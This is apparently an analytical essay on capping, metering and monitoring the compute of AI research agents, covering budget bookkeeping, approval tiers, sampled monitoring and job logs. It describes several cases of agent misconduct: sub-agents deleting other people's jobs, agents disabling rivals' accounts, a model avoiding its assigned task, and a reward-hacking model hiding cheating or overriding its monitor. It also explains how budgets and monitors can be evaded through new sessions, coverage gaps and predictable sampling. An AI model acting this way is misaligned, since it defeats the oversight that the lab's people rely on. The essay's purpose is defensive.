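A cap on each agent limits the total only if the agent can't create more agents with caps of their own. If an agent with a budget of 10,000 GPU-hours starts ten sub-agents and each inherits a copy of that budget, the sub-agents can use 100,000 GPU-hours in addition to the parent's 10,000. If each sub-agent starts ten more, the next generation can use a million. But if the software deducts each allowance from the parent's budget, the total stays at 10,000 however many sub-agents there are.

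Programmers do get this wrong in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports of budget problems from 21 open-source agent projects, and 63 of the reports were confirmed overruns. Eleven of the 110 involved agents that delegated work to several others at once. Khan searched for budget failures, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. A second person who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately with the original sorting. The reports concern charges for using language models, but a budget for GPU jobs could fail in the same way.

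Ye and Tan call the remedy a conservation law. For every resource, such as tokens or money, the agents working on a task must satisfy

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

where each c is the amount one agent uses and B is the budget for the whole task. The coordinating agent keeps a reserve, typically 10–15%, and divides the rest equally, by expected difficulty or by request. When an agent finishes, whatever it hasn't used goes back to a shared pool. With 10,000 GPU-hours and a 10% reserve, ten sub-agents get 900 each. If four of them finish after using 400 each, they return 2,000, and the pool then holds 3,000 for the other six.

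Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics with teams of three agents and reported no violations, meaning that the agents' allowances never added up to more than the team's budget. An agent can still overspend its own allowance. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software checks between actions because a model call's token count is known only when the call ends. GPU jobs are easier to control because each has a stated number of GPUs and a time limit, so the scheduler can calculate a job's maximum use before starting it.

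Deducting allowances sounds trivial, but Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, reports a mistake in doing it. Concordat is a software library that controls which actions an agent may take at each stage of a task. When one agent hands work to another, the library takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. An agent with 10,000 could therefore give a sub-agent −5,000 and end up with

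10,000 − (−5,000) = 15,000

The two budgets still add up to 10,000, so a check on the sum alone would have missed the error. Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be zero or more. It also fixes a second fault, which let agents continue after they had used up a dollar budget. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether airline agents got a customer's "yes" before changing a booking, so they provide no evidence about how well the budgets work.

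Wang's protocol also requires a person to sign for each new sub-agent. Only that person, not the parent agent, can approve a sub-agent's request to exceed its limits. The protocol deducts everything a sub-agent spends from its parent's budget, so the first agent and all the agents below it can't together spend more than the first agent was allowed.

### Ceilings that only fall

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, limits more than compute. The proposal sets six ceilings on delegated work:

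- the number of levels of delegation
- the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the agent's actions could do
- the number of irreversible actions
- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across different domains
- the cost of compute

A ceiling can stay the same or fall when one agent delegates to another, but it can't rise. The parent's past use also counts against each sub-agent's ceiling. If the parent has used 2,000 of its 10,000 GPU-hours, a sub-agent can use at most 8,000.

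Muruaga proves that the blast radius can't grow along a chain from a person to an agent to a sub-agent. But the proof covers each chain separately and doesn't limit the total across several sub-agents of the same parent. Ten sub-agents with 8,000 GPU-hours left each would all stay within their ceilings, yet together they could use 80,000 unless the software also kept a common count. Lowering the ceiling at each step helps only a little. Muruaga suggests multiplying the blast-radius ceiling by 0.7 at each delegation by default. If a lab did the same with a fresh compute budget of 10,000 GPU-hours, ten sub-agents could still use 70,000.

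The ceilings also apply to one session at a time. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the system allowed this because it doesn't track activity across sessions. An agent could escape a compute budget in the same way by opening a new session after every ten jobs. The lab therefore has to count jobs against something the agent can't renew by itself, such as the project or the researcher who set the task.

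### How a simple counter fails

Sub-agents can exceed even a shared budget if the software reads the remaining balance, checks that a job fits and only then subtracts it. Suppose 500 GPU-hours remain and two sub-agents submit jobs of 490 GPU-hours each at the same moment. Both jobs pass the check before either is subtracted, and together they use 980.

Khan reproduced this error with agents spending from a shared budget. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter and in none of 30 with a lock, which makes each request wait until the previous one has been checked and subtracted. Khan designed the test to trigger the error, so the result doesn't show how often it would happen by chance. Khan also wrote a library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or spends it twice. The library kept to the budget no better than the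 lock did, but a programmer can forget to use a lock, and the compiler would catch the equivalent mistake.

A lock doesn't help with retries, which were the largest group in Khan's collection, at 27 of the 110 reports. If an agent submits the confirmation run and the scheduler's reply is lost, the agent may submit it again. The scheduler then starts two runs, and one experiment uses 2,560 GPU-hours. Giving each request a permanent identifier lets the scheduler recognise a repeat, but an agent that restarts after a crash may give the same run a new identifier.

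Lost replies can cause overspending even when no agent submits the same job twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example, restated here for training runs. A coordinator has enough budget for two runs and gives one each to agents A and B. B completes its run. A submits its own, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has crashed and refunds A's share. B uses the refund for another run, and then A's original run finishes. The agents have completed three runs on a budget for two, or 3,840 GPU-hours instead of 2,560 if each is the size of the confirmation run.

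Waiting longer before refunding doesn't solve this, because the coordinator still can't tell a run that never started from one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang also prove that no method can do everything a lab might want when the network fails. If two groups of agents lose contact while one run remains in the budget, they can't both be free to launch it without risking two runs. The coordinator has to assign that run to one group beforehand, and the other group must wait even if the first never uses it.

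### Reserving the maximum before launch

Zhu and Wang's solution is to set aside the most a job could cost before launching it, and to release nothing until the outcome is certain. For a run on 64 GPUs with a time limit of 24 hours, it would work like this:

1. The software checks the balance and reserves 64 × 24 = 1,536 GPU-hours in a single step, so no other request can claim them. It saves the reservation to disk.
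2. It marks the reservation as possibly spent and signs a permit for this exact job. Only then does it send the job to the scheduler.
3. The scheduler checks the permit and accepts the job once. If the same request arrives again, it returns its earlier answer and starts nothing.
4. The run finishes after 20 hours. On receiving the scheduler's signed record, the software charges 1,280 GPU-hours and returns the other 256 to the budget.

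If the scheduler's reply gets lost after step 2, the 1,536 GPU-hours stay reserved. The software can release them only with proof that the scheduler never accepted the job and will reject it if it arrives late. If no proof ever comes, the lab can write the amount off but not spend it again. In a slightly simplified form, the following sum must hold after every step:

available + being transferred + reserved + possibly spent + spent + written off = budget

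With a budget of 10,000, the available amount falls to 8,464 at launch and rises to 8,720 when the run finishes. A crash at any point may leave some of the budget unusable, but it can't create more.

This works only if something enforces the maximum. For GPU-hours, a scheduler can do this by stopping jobs at their time limit, and Slurm's "safe" option prevents a job from starting if it might not finish within its cap. A maximum on tokens is harder to enforce because, as Khan points out, companies charge for the hidden reasoning of some models, and the usual limit on answer length doesn't cover it.

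Reserving the maximum also ties up budget that jobs don't need. Khan's default method reserved about 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was 2.5. A method that learned from earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. If research agents routinely requested four times as long as their jobs took, a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours would allow only 2,500 GPU-hours of real work at once. The unused part comes back when each job ends, so this mostly delays work. Budgets assigned to idle sub-agents waste more, since they may stay unused until the project finishes.

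Zhu and Wang used software to explore every possible sequence of events in a small model of their design, with two agents and two units of budget. The software found no overspending in any of the 16,592 states the model could reach. When they changed the rules to allow refunds after a timeout, it found a violation within four steps. They also tested splitting and merging budgets in a separate model, where the software found that a weakened version that accepted outdated records produced eight claims on four units of budget.

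Second, they built a working version from two programs with separate databases and ran it through ten scenarios with crashes, lost replies and late completions, killing a program nine times. An independent checker found no overspending in these scenarios, but did detect it when they allowed refunds after a timeout. The working version didn't move budgets between databases or merge them, so only the models cover those steps. The tests also didn't involve a language model, GPU cluster or production system. They are good evidence that the bookkeeping survives the crashes Zhu and Wang tried, but a lab would still have to show that its own scheduler follows the same rules.

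The guarantee also assumes that agents can launch jobs only through the software that tracks the budget. An agent that finds a researcher's password, or a machine outside the scheduler's control, can run jobs that the software doesn't count.

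## Whether the size of a job shows how much harm it can do

All the limits described so far count GPU-hours, so they protect a lab only from harms that grow with the size of a job, such as wasted money. But an agent can delete a month's training data with one command that uses no GPU.

### The case for using size

A scheduler can calculate a job's maximum size before the job starts, but it has no such way to work out the job's purpose.

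Regulators have similar reasons for using size to decide which AI models need attention. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the best measure because regulators can measure it early, outsiders can verify it, and it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

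The most capable models are also hard to build without a lot of compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the hardware needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. An agent couldn't train one within a small tier unless it split the run into many jobs, and a cap on its total use would limit that. Some training techniques also need large runs before they help. In the *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) experiments, one group of techniques made small models worse but worked better as the models grew. Others helped at every scale, so an agent could test those in small jobs.

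Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, warn against using compute alone to choose safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and argues that it shouldn't define when a risky activity may go ahead. A spending limit uses compute this way, because it lets every job below the limit go ahead. Size is a good way to find some of the jobs worth examining, but it is weak evidence that the rest are safe.

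### What 500 GPU-hours can train

To compare a lab's threshold in GPU-hours with these legal thresholds, one has to convert it into operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of GPUs, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each GPU, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the job achieves. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 500 H100-hours come to

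500 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ operations

A second formula estimates the compute needed to train many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 7 × 10²⁰ operations are enough for about 17 billion tokens.

That isn't much for training a model from scratch. One of the Commission's examples, a model about half that size, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many. But an agent can instead continue training a finished model, and for that, 17 billion tokens is a lot of new material, equivalent to 170,000 books of 100,000 tokens each.

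Much shorter training can change how a model behaves. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 40 runs that each trained a small set of added parameters for 200 steps on harmless data. In 22 of them, the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. If each step used 16 examples of 500 tokens and the model had 7 billion parameters, one such run would take about three minutes on an H100. An agent could do 10,000 of them with 500 GPU-hours.

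A reviewer might not notice the damage, because measurements of the models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a similar result, in which the internal signal for refusing survived the training but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. The reviewer would have to test whether the model refuses. A weakened copy harms nobody if the agent deletes it after the experiment, but it could do harm if the lab put it in a product.

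The Commission uses a much higher threshold for modified models. A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model above, a third is about 17,500 H100-hours. The rule determines who must document the model and assess its risks, so it is a poor guide to which jobs an agent may launch alone.

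### Discoveries from small experiments

Small jobs can also lead to important research results. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 techniques found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For 17 of the 36, the experiments in the original paper took fewer than 7 × 10²⁰ operations. These 17 include the Transformer, the design most language models now use.

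| | Operations | H100-hours at 40% utilisation | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments for the Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 | $56 |
| A 500 GPU-hour tier | 7 × 10²⁰ | 500 | $1,000 |
| EU threshold for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 70,000 | $140,000 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 7 million | $14 million |

Nine of the 17 techniques took a negligible number of operations, but most of these needed a lot of hardware at once. Researchers tested one of them on GPUs with the combined speed of about 350 H100s. A ten-minute run on 350 GPUs would use only 58 GPU-hours, so a lab that wants to review such experiments needs a threshold for the number of GPUs as well as for GPU-hours.

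These estimates leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the techniques took more compute to develop than estimated. Barnett also found that the compute used for new techniques, excluding those that needed a negligible amount, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued until 2028, the median technique would take 10²⁴ operations, or about 700,000 H100-hours, and a size threshold would easily catch it.

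Discoveries aren't harmful in themselves, and labs use research agents partly to make them. The worry is that an agent could find a much cheaper way to train powerful models without anyone at the lab noticing. EU rules offer little help here. The Commission lets companies exclude exploratory research from a model's training compute if it improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", so it is unclear how to count experiments whose lessons only an agent uses.

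### Why lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem

A lab could respond by reviewing smaller jobs, but it would have to keep lowering its threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a result that takes 500 GPU-hours today would take 8 to 167 GPU-hours a year from now.

A lower threshold would also catch mostly harmless work. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, simulated the compute needed for disinformation, targeted phishing emails, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. Ten V100s would have been enough for any of these campaigns. All the ordinary academic and business tasks that Puri examined, including spam detection and predicting protein structures, needed more compute, so a threshold low enough to catch the campaigns would have caught those tasks too. The simulations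 assumed fairly small models, and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such models can carry out these campaigns.

Using a dangerous model takes far less hardware than training one. According to Barnett, a model that needed 10,000 GPUs or more for training can run on a few. An agent that ran a model with strong hacking abilities on 8 GPUs for a day would use 192 GPU-hours, well below a threshold of 500.

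An agent can do some of the worst damage without using any GPUs. The agents in Anthropic's shared-server test used ordinary commands to disable their rivals' accounts and kill the rivals' programs. An agent could destroy up to 1,280 GPU-hours of work in a second by deleting the saved progress of the confirmation run described earlier.

### Tiers by kind of action

A lab can instead require approval based on what an action does and where. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes such a scheme for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. It distinguishes three environments: development, where programmers try things out; staging, where they test changes before release; and production, the live system that customers use.

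| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to apply it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to a person | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

The agent has to send its actions through a gateway, a program that checks each one against the lab's rules. The gateway checks the details of a command as well as its name, because a command that adds copies of a program can also shut it down by reducing the copies to zero. A person's approval covers only the exact action they saw, and it expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. Kubernetes also checks some of the same rules, in case the agent has stolen a password and bypassed the gateway.

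Podala Narasimha also gives each agent a budget for changes. If the agent keeps failing to fix the same fault, or the gateway keeps refusing its requests, a circuit breaker stops it and hands the problem to a person. Such a breaker would have helped with Modal's agent, which kept extending the time limit on a step that never finished.

Podala Narasimha, the independent researcher who designed the scheme, reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows agents down. The paper acknowledges that such rules can't judge whether a permitted action is wise, and that reviewers may tire of approval requests. The scheme also wasn't designed to ration GPUs. If a lab treated an agent's own project folder as a development environment, the agent could launch a 20,000 GPU-hour run there without asking anyone.

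### One rule for size and kind

A lab can combine the two approaches by applying whichever rule is stricter. The following illustration uses the size tiers from the earlier schedule:

| What the job can affect | Up to 100 GPU-hours | 100 to 2,000 | Above 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own project | Nobody | Researcher | Researcher and cluster manager |
| Models or data that colleagues use | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher and cluster manager |
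| A live product | Researcher and product's owner | Researcher and product's owner | Researcher, product's owner and cluster manager |
| Deletion of other people's work | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Under this rule, an agent could run a 200-step training job on its own copy of a model without asking, but it would need a researcher's approval to replace the copy that its colleagues use, even though copying the file takes no GPU-hours. The researcher could ask for a test of the model's refusals before approving the replacement.

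The software should choose the row based on the job's permissions, not on the agent's description of it. If a job can write only to the agent's own folder and has no network access, it belongs in the first row. This also encourages agents to request fewer permissions, since jobs with fewer permissions start sooner.

The number of extra reviews depends on how often agents do things that others can't easily undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In the example week of 1,000 jobs, people reviewed the 50 jobs above 100 GPU-hours. If 0.8% of the other 950 also needed review, that would add about 8 jobs, which would take 80 minutes to review at ten minutes each. Those 8 jobs would use only 80 GPU-hours in total, so reviewing them would barely reduce unobserved compute,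 even if one of them was the most dangerous job of the week.

But an agent takes many actions for every job it launches. At 100 actions per job, the agents would take 100,000 actions in the week, and 0.8% of those is 800. Reviewing those 800 actions would take more than 13 hours even at one minute each, compared with a little over 8 hours for the 50 large jobs. It would also mean about 160 requests per working day, enough to cause the fatigue that Anthropic saw in its testers.

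Making more actions reversible would reduce this number. For example, the storage system could keep deleted files for a week before erasing them, so that people could restore them. If measures like this made nine in ten of the irreversible actions reversible, the remaining 80 reviews would take about 80 minutes.

The 0.8% figure is only a rough guide for a research lab. About half of the actions came from software engineering, Claude classified them, and Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. A lab could get a better estimate by running the combined rule for a month without enforcing it and counting the requests it would have sent to people.

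### Where the compute went when OpenAI restricted Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI limited jobs by kind rather than size when it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments. The rule applied to every job that used the model. The company had recently paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

In the week after the restriction, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their GPUs, while a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI published only percentages, but together they imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs before the restriction. For every 1,000 GPUs in use, the change would have looked like this:

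| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* took this as showing how little a safety restriction achieves, even at a company that wants it to work. But OpenAI was trying to keep one model in secure environments, and the restriction could do that even if the other GPUs stayed busy. The criticism would be fair if OpenAI had been trying to slow its research down.

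The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning at one company. Use of the other models might have risen anyway, and some compute may have moved to work outside the analysis. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and that, anecdotally, researchers found other uses for the hardware.

An agent could shift its compute in the same way. Suppose an agent uses 5,000 GPU-hours a week to train models that colleagues share, and the lab limits this training to 2,000. If the agent moved 85% of the other 3,000 to different jobs, its total use would fall by only 450, so the lab would still need an overall cap.

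Moving the compute can also reduce the share of it that reviewers see. If OpenAI's reviewers had examined only Astra-class jobs, they would have covered about 26% of the GPUs in these workloads before the restriction and 11% after it. The number of GPUs doing unexamined work would have risen from 745 to 873 per 1,000.

Whether this makes a lab less safe depends on what replaces the restricted jobs. Experiments on a weaker model are probably less dangerous than the same experiments on Astra. But an agent that has to ask before changing a shared model might instead copy it into its own folder, train the copy and persuade colleagues to use it. The combined rule covers this only if giving the copy to colleagues also requires approval.

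Agents may also find uses that no rule mentions. Podala Narasimha's sample policy blocks any action that no rule allows. A lab could adopt a milder version that sends unfamiliar kinds of job to a person until someone decides which row of the table they belong in.

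## Whether a recorded job is a job that someone has examined

A lab that caps its agents' GPU-hours also records every job counted against the cap. Some people regard this metering as a form of oversight in itself. The cap stops an agent at a known total, the log shows which account held which GPUs and when, and software can send an alert if usage jumps in the middle of the night. Others object that metering records how much compute an agent used but not what the compute was for. The researcher who mined bitcoin on supercomputers used accounts that were recording his usage the whole time.

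The first view is adequate for limiting waste, since a lab that can tolerate losing 10,000 GPU-hours may not need to know what each one was used for. But metering alone still lets agents use compute up to the cap without anyone observing what they do with it.

Some meters don't even record the amount of computing very precisely. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page about one of its clusters, reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date and estimates that renting them would have cost $2.7 million. The page says it can only estimate the cost because Slurm's records on that cluster show that a job used a GPU but not which model.

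### Three days before anyone read the notebook

A fuller record doesn't help if nobody reads it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude was supposed to find new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave, so that researchers could study them. It improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. According to thezvi's newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company discovered this only three days later, when someone read the notebook. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), attributes the delay to a dashboard that looked healthy. An agent with 64 GPUs could use 4,608 GPU-hours in three days (64 × 72).

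People can't read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half their working week. By August, agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees responded partly by building tools to keep track of their agents. Labs also have AI models read the records and pass the worrying ones to people.

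### How much of its agents' work Anthropic monitors

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a detailed description of such a system. Two Claude models act as monitors, reading what agents did after they did it. One sees only the agent's output, including its reasoning, and the other also sees the prompt. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's analysis, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic they read:

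| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Output | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Actions that might have an impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
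| Remaining traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The second monitor also reads whatever the first one flags, and about half of the text from the agent programs reaches it at some point. These rates apply to most internal users. Anthropic doesn't monitor some non-coding use at all. It logs most of that use, but the logs go unexamined.

The rates depend mainly on which program runs the agent and what kind of action it takes, and GPU-hours don't affect them. A researcher who replaces a common coding agent with a home-made script might therefore lower the rate for the same experiments from 25% to 0.2% without intending to hide anything.

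The monitors also check for particular kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging a task, weakening security or making agents harder to observe. Neither the monitors nor the classifiers that approve agents' actions assess whether a job is worth running.

### The agent that deleted other jobs

According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or monitoring the employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with fewer safeguards than usual, which were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs.

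Anthropic found out about the agents through the deletion. Without it, the agents might have kept running for much longer. The company believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record of what it was doing.

A scheduler's log can show which account cancelled which jobs, but only the transcript of the agent's reasoning might show whether it thought the jobs were its own. A better meter would not have settled that question. A budget would not have prevented the deletion either.

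Anthropic says that controls it has since introduced would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running with so few safeguards. It also acknowledged in the August report that its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters. A single incident that the company chose to disclose can't show how often such incidents happen. Unmonitored agents that break nothing are unlikely to appear in any list of incidents.

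### What a 0.2% sample catches

Suppose a monitor reads a random share p of an agent's actions, with a separate draw for each. The chance that it reads at least one of n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 actions, this gives 18% at a rate of 0.2% and 99.4% at a rate of 5%.

| Share read | 1 action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
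| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated behavior but poor at finding single acts. If an agent wastes compute in the same way a thousand times, even the 0.2% rate will probably pick up an example. At that rate, the monitor would have a 1 in 500 chance of reading a single destructive command.

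Reading an action also doesn't guarantee recognising that something is wrong with it. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then review about 50 cases a week by hand. thezvi reports that this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. If nearly all of the 50 weekly cases are false alarms, people would have to review roughly 50 × 185 = 9,250 a week without the filter. At ten minutes each, that would take about 39 people working full time, whereas one person can review the 50 in a little over eight hours.

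Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the bad actions it reads, the filter keeps half of those, and a reviewer recognises 90% of the ones that remain. Each bad action the monitor reads then has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% chance of being caught. If the monitor reads 5% of actions, the chance of catching at least one of 100 bad actions is 84%, compared with 99.4% if every bad action it read were caught. If it reads 0.2%, the chance is 7% rather than 18%.

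Reviewers sometimes misjudge the warnings they examine. Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains its models), but Anthropic found that people had dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies publish separate figures for the share of output they monitor, the share of planted attacks that reach a person, the share that the person escalates, and the time this takes. GovAI notes that, in one test reported by OpenAI, the company's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

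### Why 100 actions may count as one

These calculations all assume that the actions are independent, which they seldom are. If the software picks whole sessions instead of single actions, and an agent takes all 100 actions in one session, a single draw decides whether the monitor reads them. At a 5% rate, the chance that it reads any of them is 5%, not 99.4%.

Gaps in coverage have a similar effect. Suppose a monitor reads 5% of the actions of half a lab's agents and none of the other half's. If one agent takes 100 bad actions and is equally likely to be in either half, the monitor has about a 50% chance of reading at least one of them. The average rate of 2.5% would suggest a 92% chance. Anthropic's sub-agents were all in the unmonitored part, so starting more of them would not have made detection more likely.

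A monitor's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it mistakes one disguised training run for an ordinary experiment, it will probably make the same mistake with the next 99. In the extreme case, where it classifies all 100 the same way, having it read all of them is no better than having it read one.

The agent might also know where the gaps in the monitoring are. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that a model that understands its situation well enough could in principle predict some of what goes unmonitored. The company withheld the details from the public version. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi proposes giving every output some random chance of inspection, however harmless it looks, so that no kind of action is certain to escape review.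 If that chance were very low, most individual acts would still go uninspected.

### What a useful record contains

A reviewer needs to be able to tell from a record what the job was for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log that includes this kind of detail. The log is meant to let outsiders check whether an AI company has moved compute away from making its models more capable, but it would also help a lab keep track of its own agents.

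The log would account for all of a company's compute in GPU-hours and sort it into four types: research and development, serving customers, internal use of models, and monitoring. For a research job, it would list the owner, GPU type, time, code and datasets. It would also link the job to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents that the job started. For internal use of a model, the log would identify the model, keep the transcript in most cases, and link to any research jobs that the model launched.

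For the 64-GPU confirmation run from the invented data-ordering project, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The researcher who set the task | Whom to ask |
| Hardware and time | 64 H100s, 20 hours | Whether 1,280 GPU-hours is reasonable |
| Code and data | The exact script and dataset | Whether the run compares data orderings |
| Started by | The agent, with its transcript | Why the agent wanted the run |
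| Jobs and agents it started | None | Whether the work spread |
| Examined by | The researcher, 9 a.m. | How much compute went unobserved |

The last field is an addition to Dean and Larsen's list. Without it, a lab can calculate how many GPU-hours its agents used but not how many of those hours went to jobs that someone has examined.

The links matter most when agents start other agents. With complete links, someone investigating the deleted jobs at Anthropic could have traced the deletion from the sub-agent to the main agent and then to the employee's request. But a missing entry breaks the chain, and Anthropic had no log of the employee's use of AI.

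Job record fields that are filled in automatically are more trustworthy than those the agent writes. The scheduler can save a copy of the code when the job starts, and the storage system can record which data the job read. If the agent writes a description such as "confirmation run for data ordering", the reviewer still has to compare it with the code.

### Drawing jobs at random

With good records, a lab can let small jobs run freely and examine some of them afterwards. In the example week of 1,000 jobs, people reviewed the 50 largest before launch and nobody looked at the other 950. Reviewing 50 of those at random would take about eight more hours. If ten of the 950 had trained something that nobody asked for, the sample would have a 42% chance of including at least one of them. If ten such jobs ran every week and the lab reviewed a new sample each time, the chance would reach 89% after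 four weeks. A single bad job in a single week would have only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

How a lab samples jobs affects what it finds. Dean and Larsen suggest taking the projects that a company says don't improve its models' capabilities, drawing about 30 at random in proportion to the compute they use, and publishing descriptions of them. This suits their purpose because a large mislabelled project would distort the totals most. If a lab sampled jobs from the example week this way, about 23 of 30 draws would land on the five largest jobs, which people had already reviewed, and only about two on the 950 small ones. Giving each small job an equal chance of being drawn would cover them far better.

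Random review reduces unobserved compute only on average. If reviewers promptly examine one in twenty of an agent's 10 GPU-hour jobs, the agent will use an average of 200 GPU-hours before someone examines one. About one time in twenty, it will run 58 jobs, or 580 GPU-hours, without any review. Random review sets no upper limit on unobserved compute, so the lab still needs a cap.

Records can also be useful long after the event. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers, about 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model search the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, the search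 flagged 62 of them, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in those. Anthropic could check only because it had kept the transcripts, and the check still came up to eleven months late.

### Who keeps the meter

Even a detailed log can omit jobs that never went through the scheduler. To find them, a lab can compare the scheduler's records with measurements of GPU use. Suppose the scheduler recorded jobs holding 20,000 GPU-hours yesterday, while sensors on the machines recorded 21,500 GPU-hours of activity. Then at least 1,500 GPU-hours of work ran outside the scheduler.

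Matching totals don't prove that no programs ran outside the recorded jobs. If the recorded jobs reserved 20,000 GPU-hours but left 3,000 idle, and other programs used 3,000 elsewhere, the recorded and measured totals would both be 20,000. The lab has to compare the totals for each machine. It also needs a list of what is running on each one to find a second program on GPUs that a job already holds.

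The "idle" category is also worth checking. Dean and Larsen include spare machines, downtime and new equipment that isn't yet in use, and their example company reports 7% of its compute as idle. On 1,000 GPUs, that is 1,680 GPU-hours a day, more than the confirmation run used. If the company calculated idle compute by subtracting its logged jobs from the total, it would count any unlogged jobs as idle.

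The comparison is worthless if the agent can edit either side of it, and some evidence suggests that a badly trained agent would try. Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by cheating, and thezvi reports that when researchers told this model they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the attempts or override its monitor. Because of that training, the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would do the same. But keeping the records out of an agent's reach takes little work. The scheduler can write them to a machine where agents have no account, and other software can raise an alarm when entries stop arriving.

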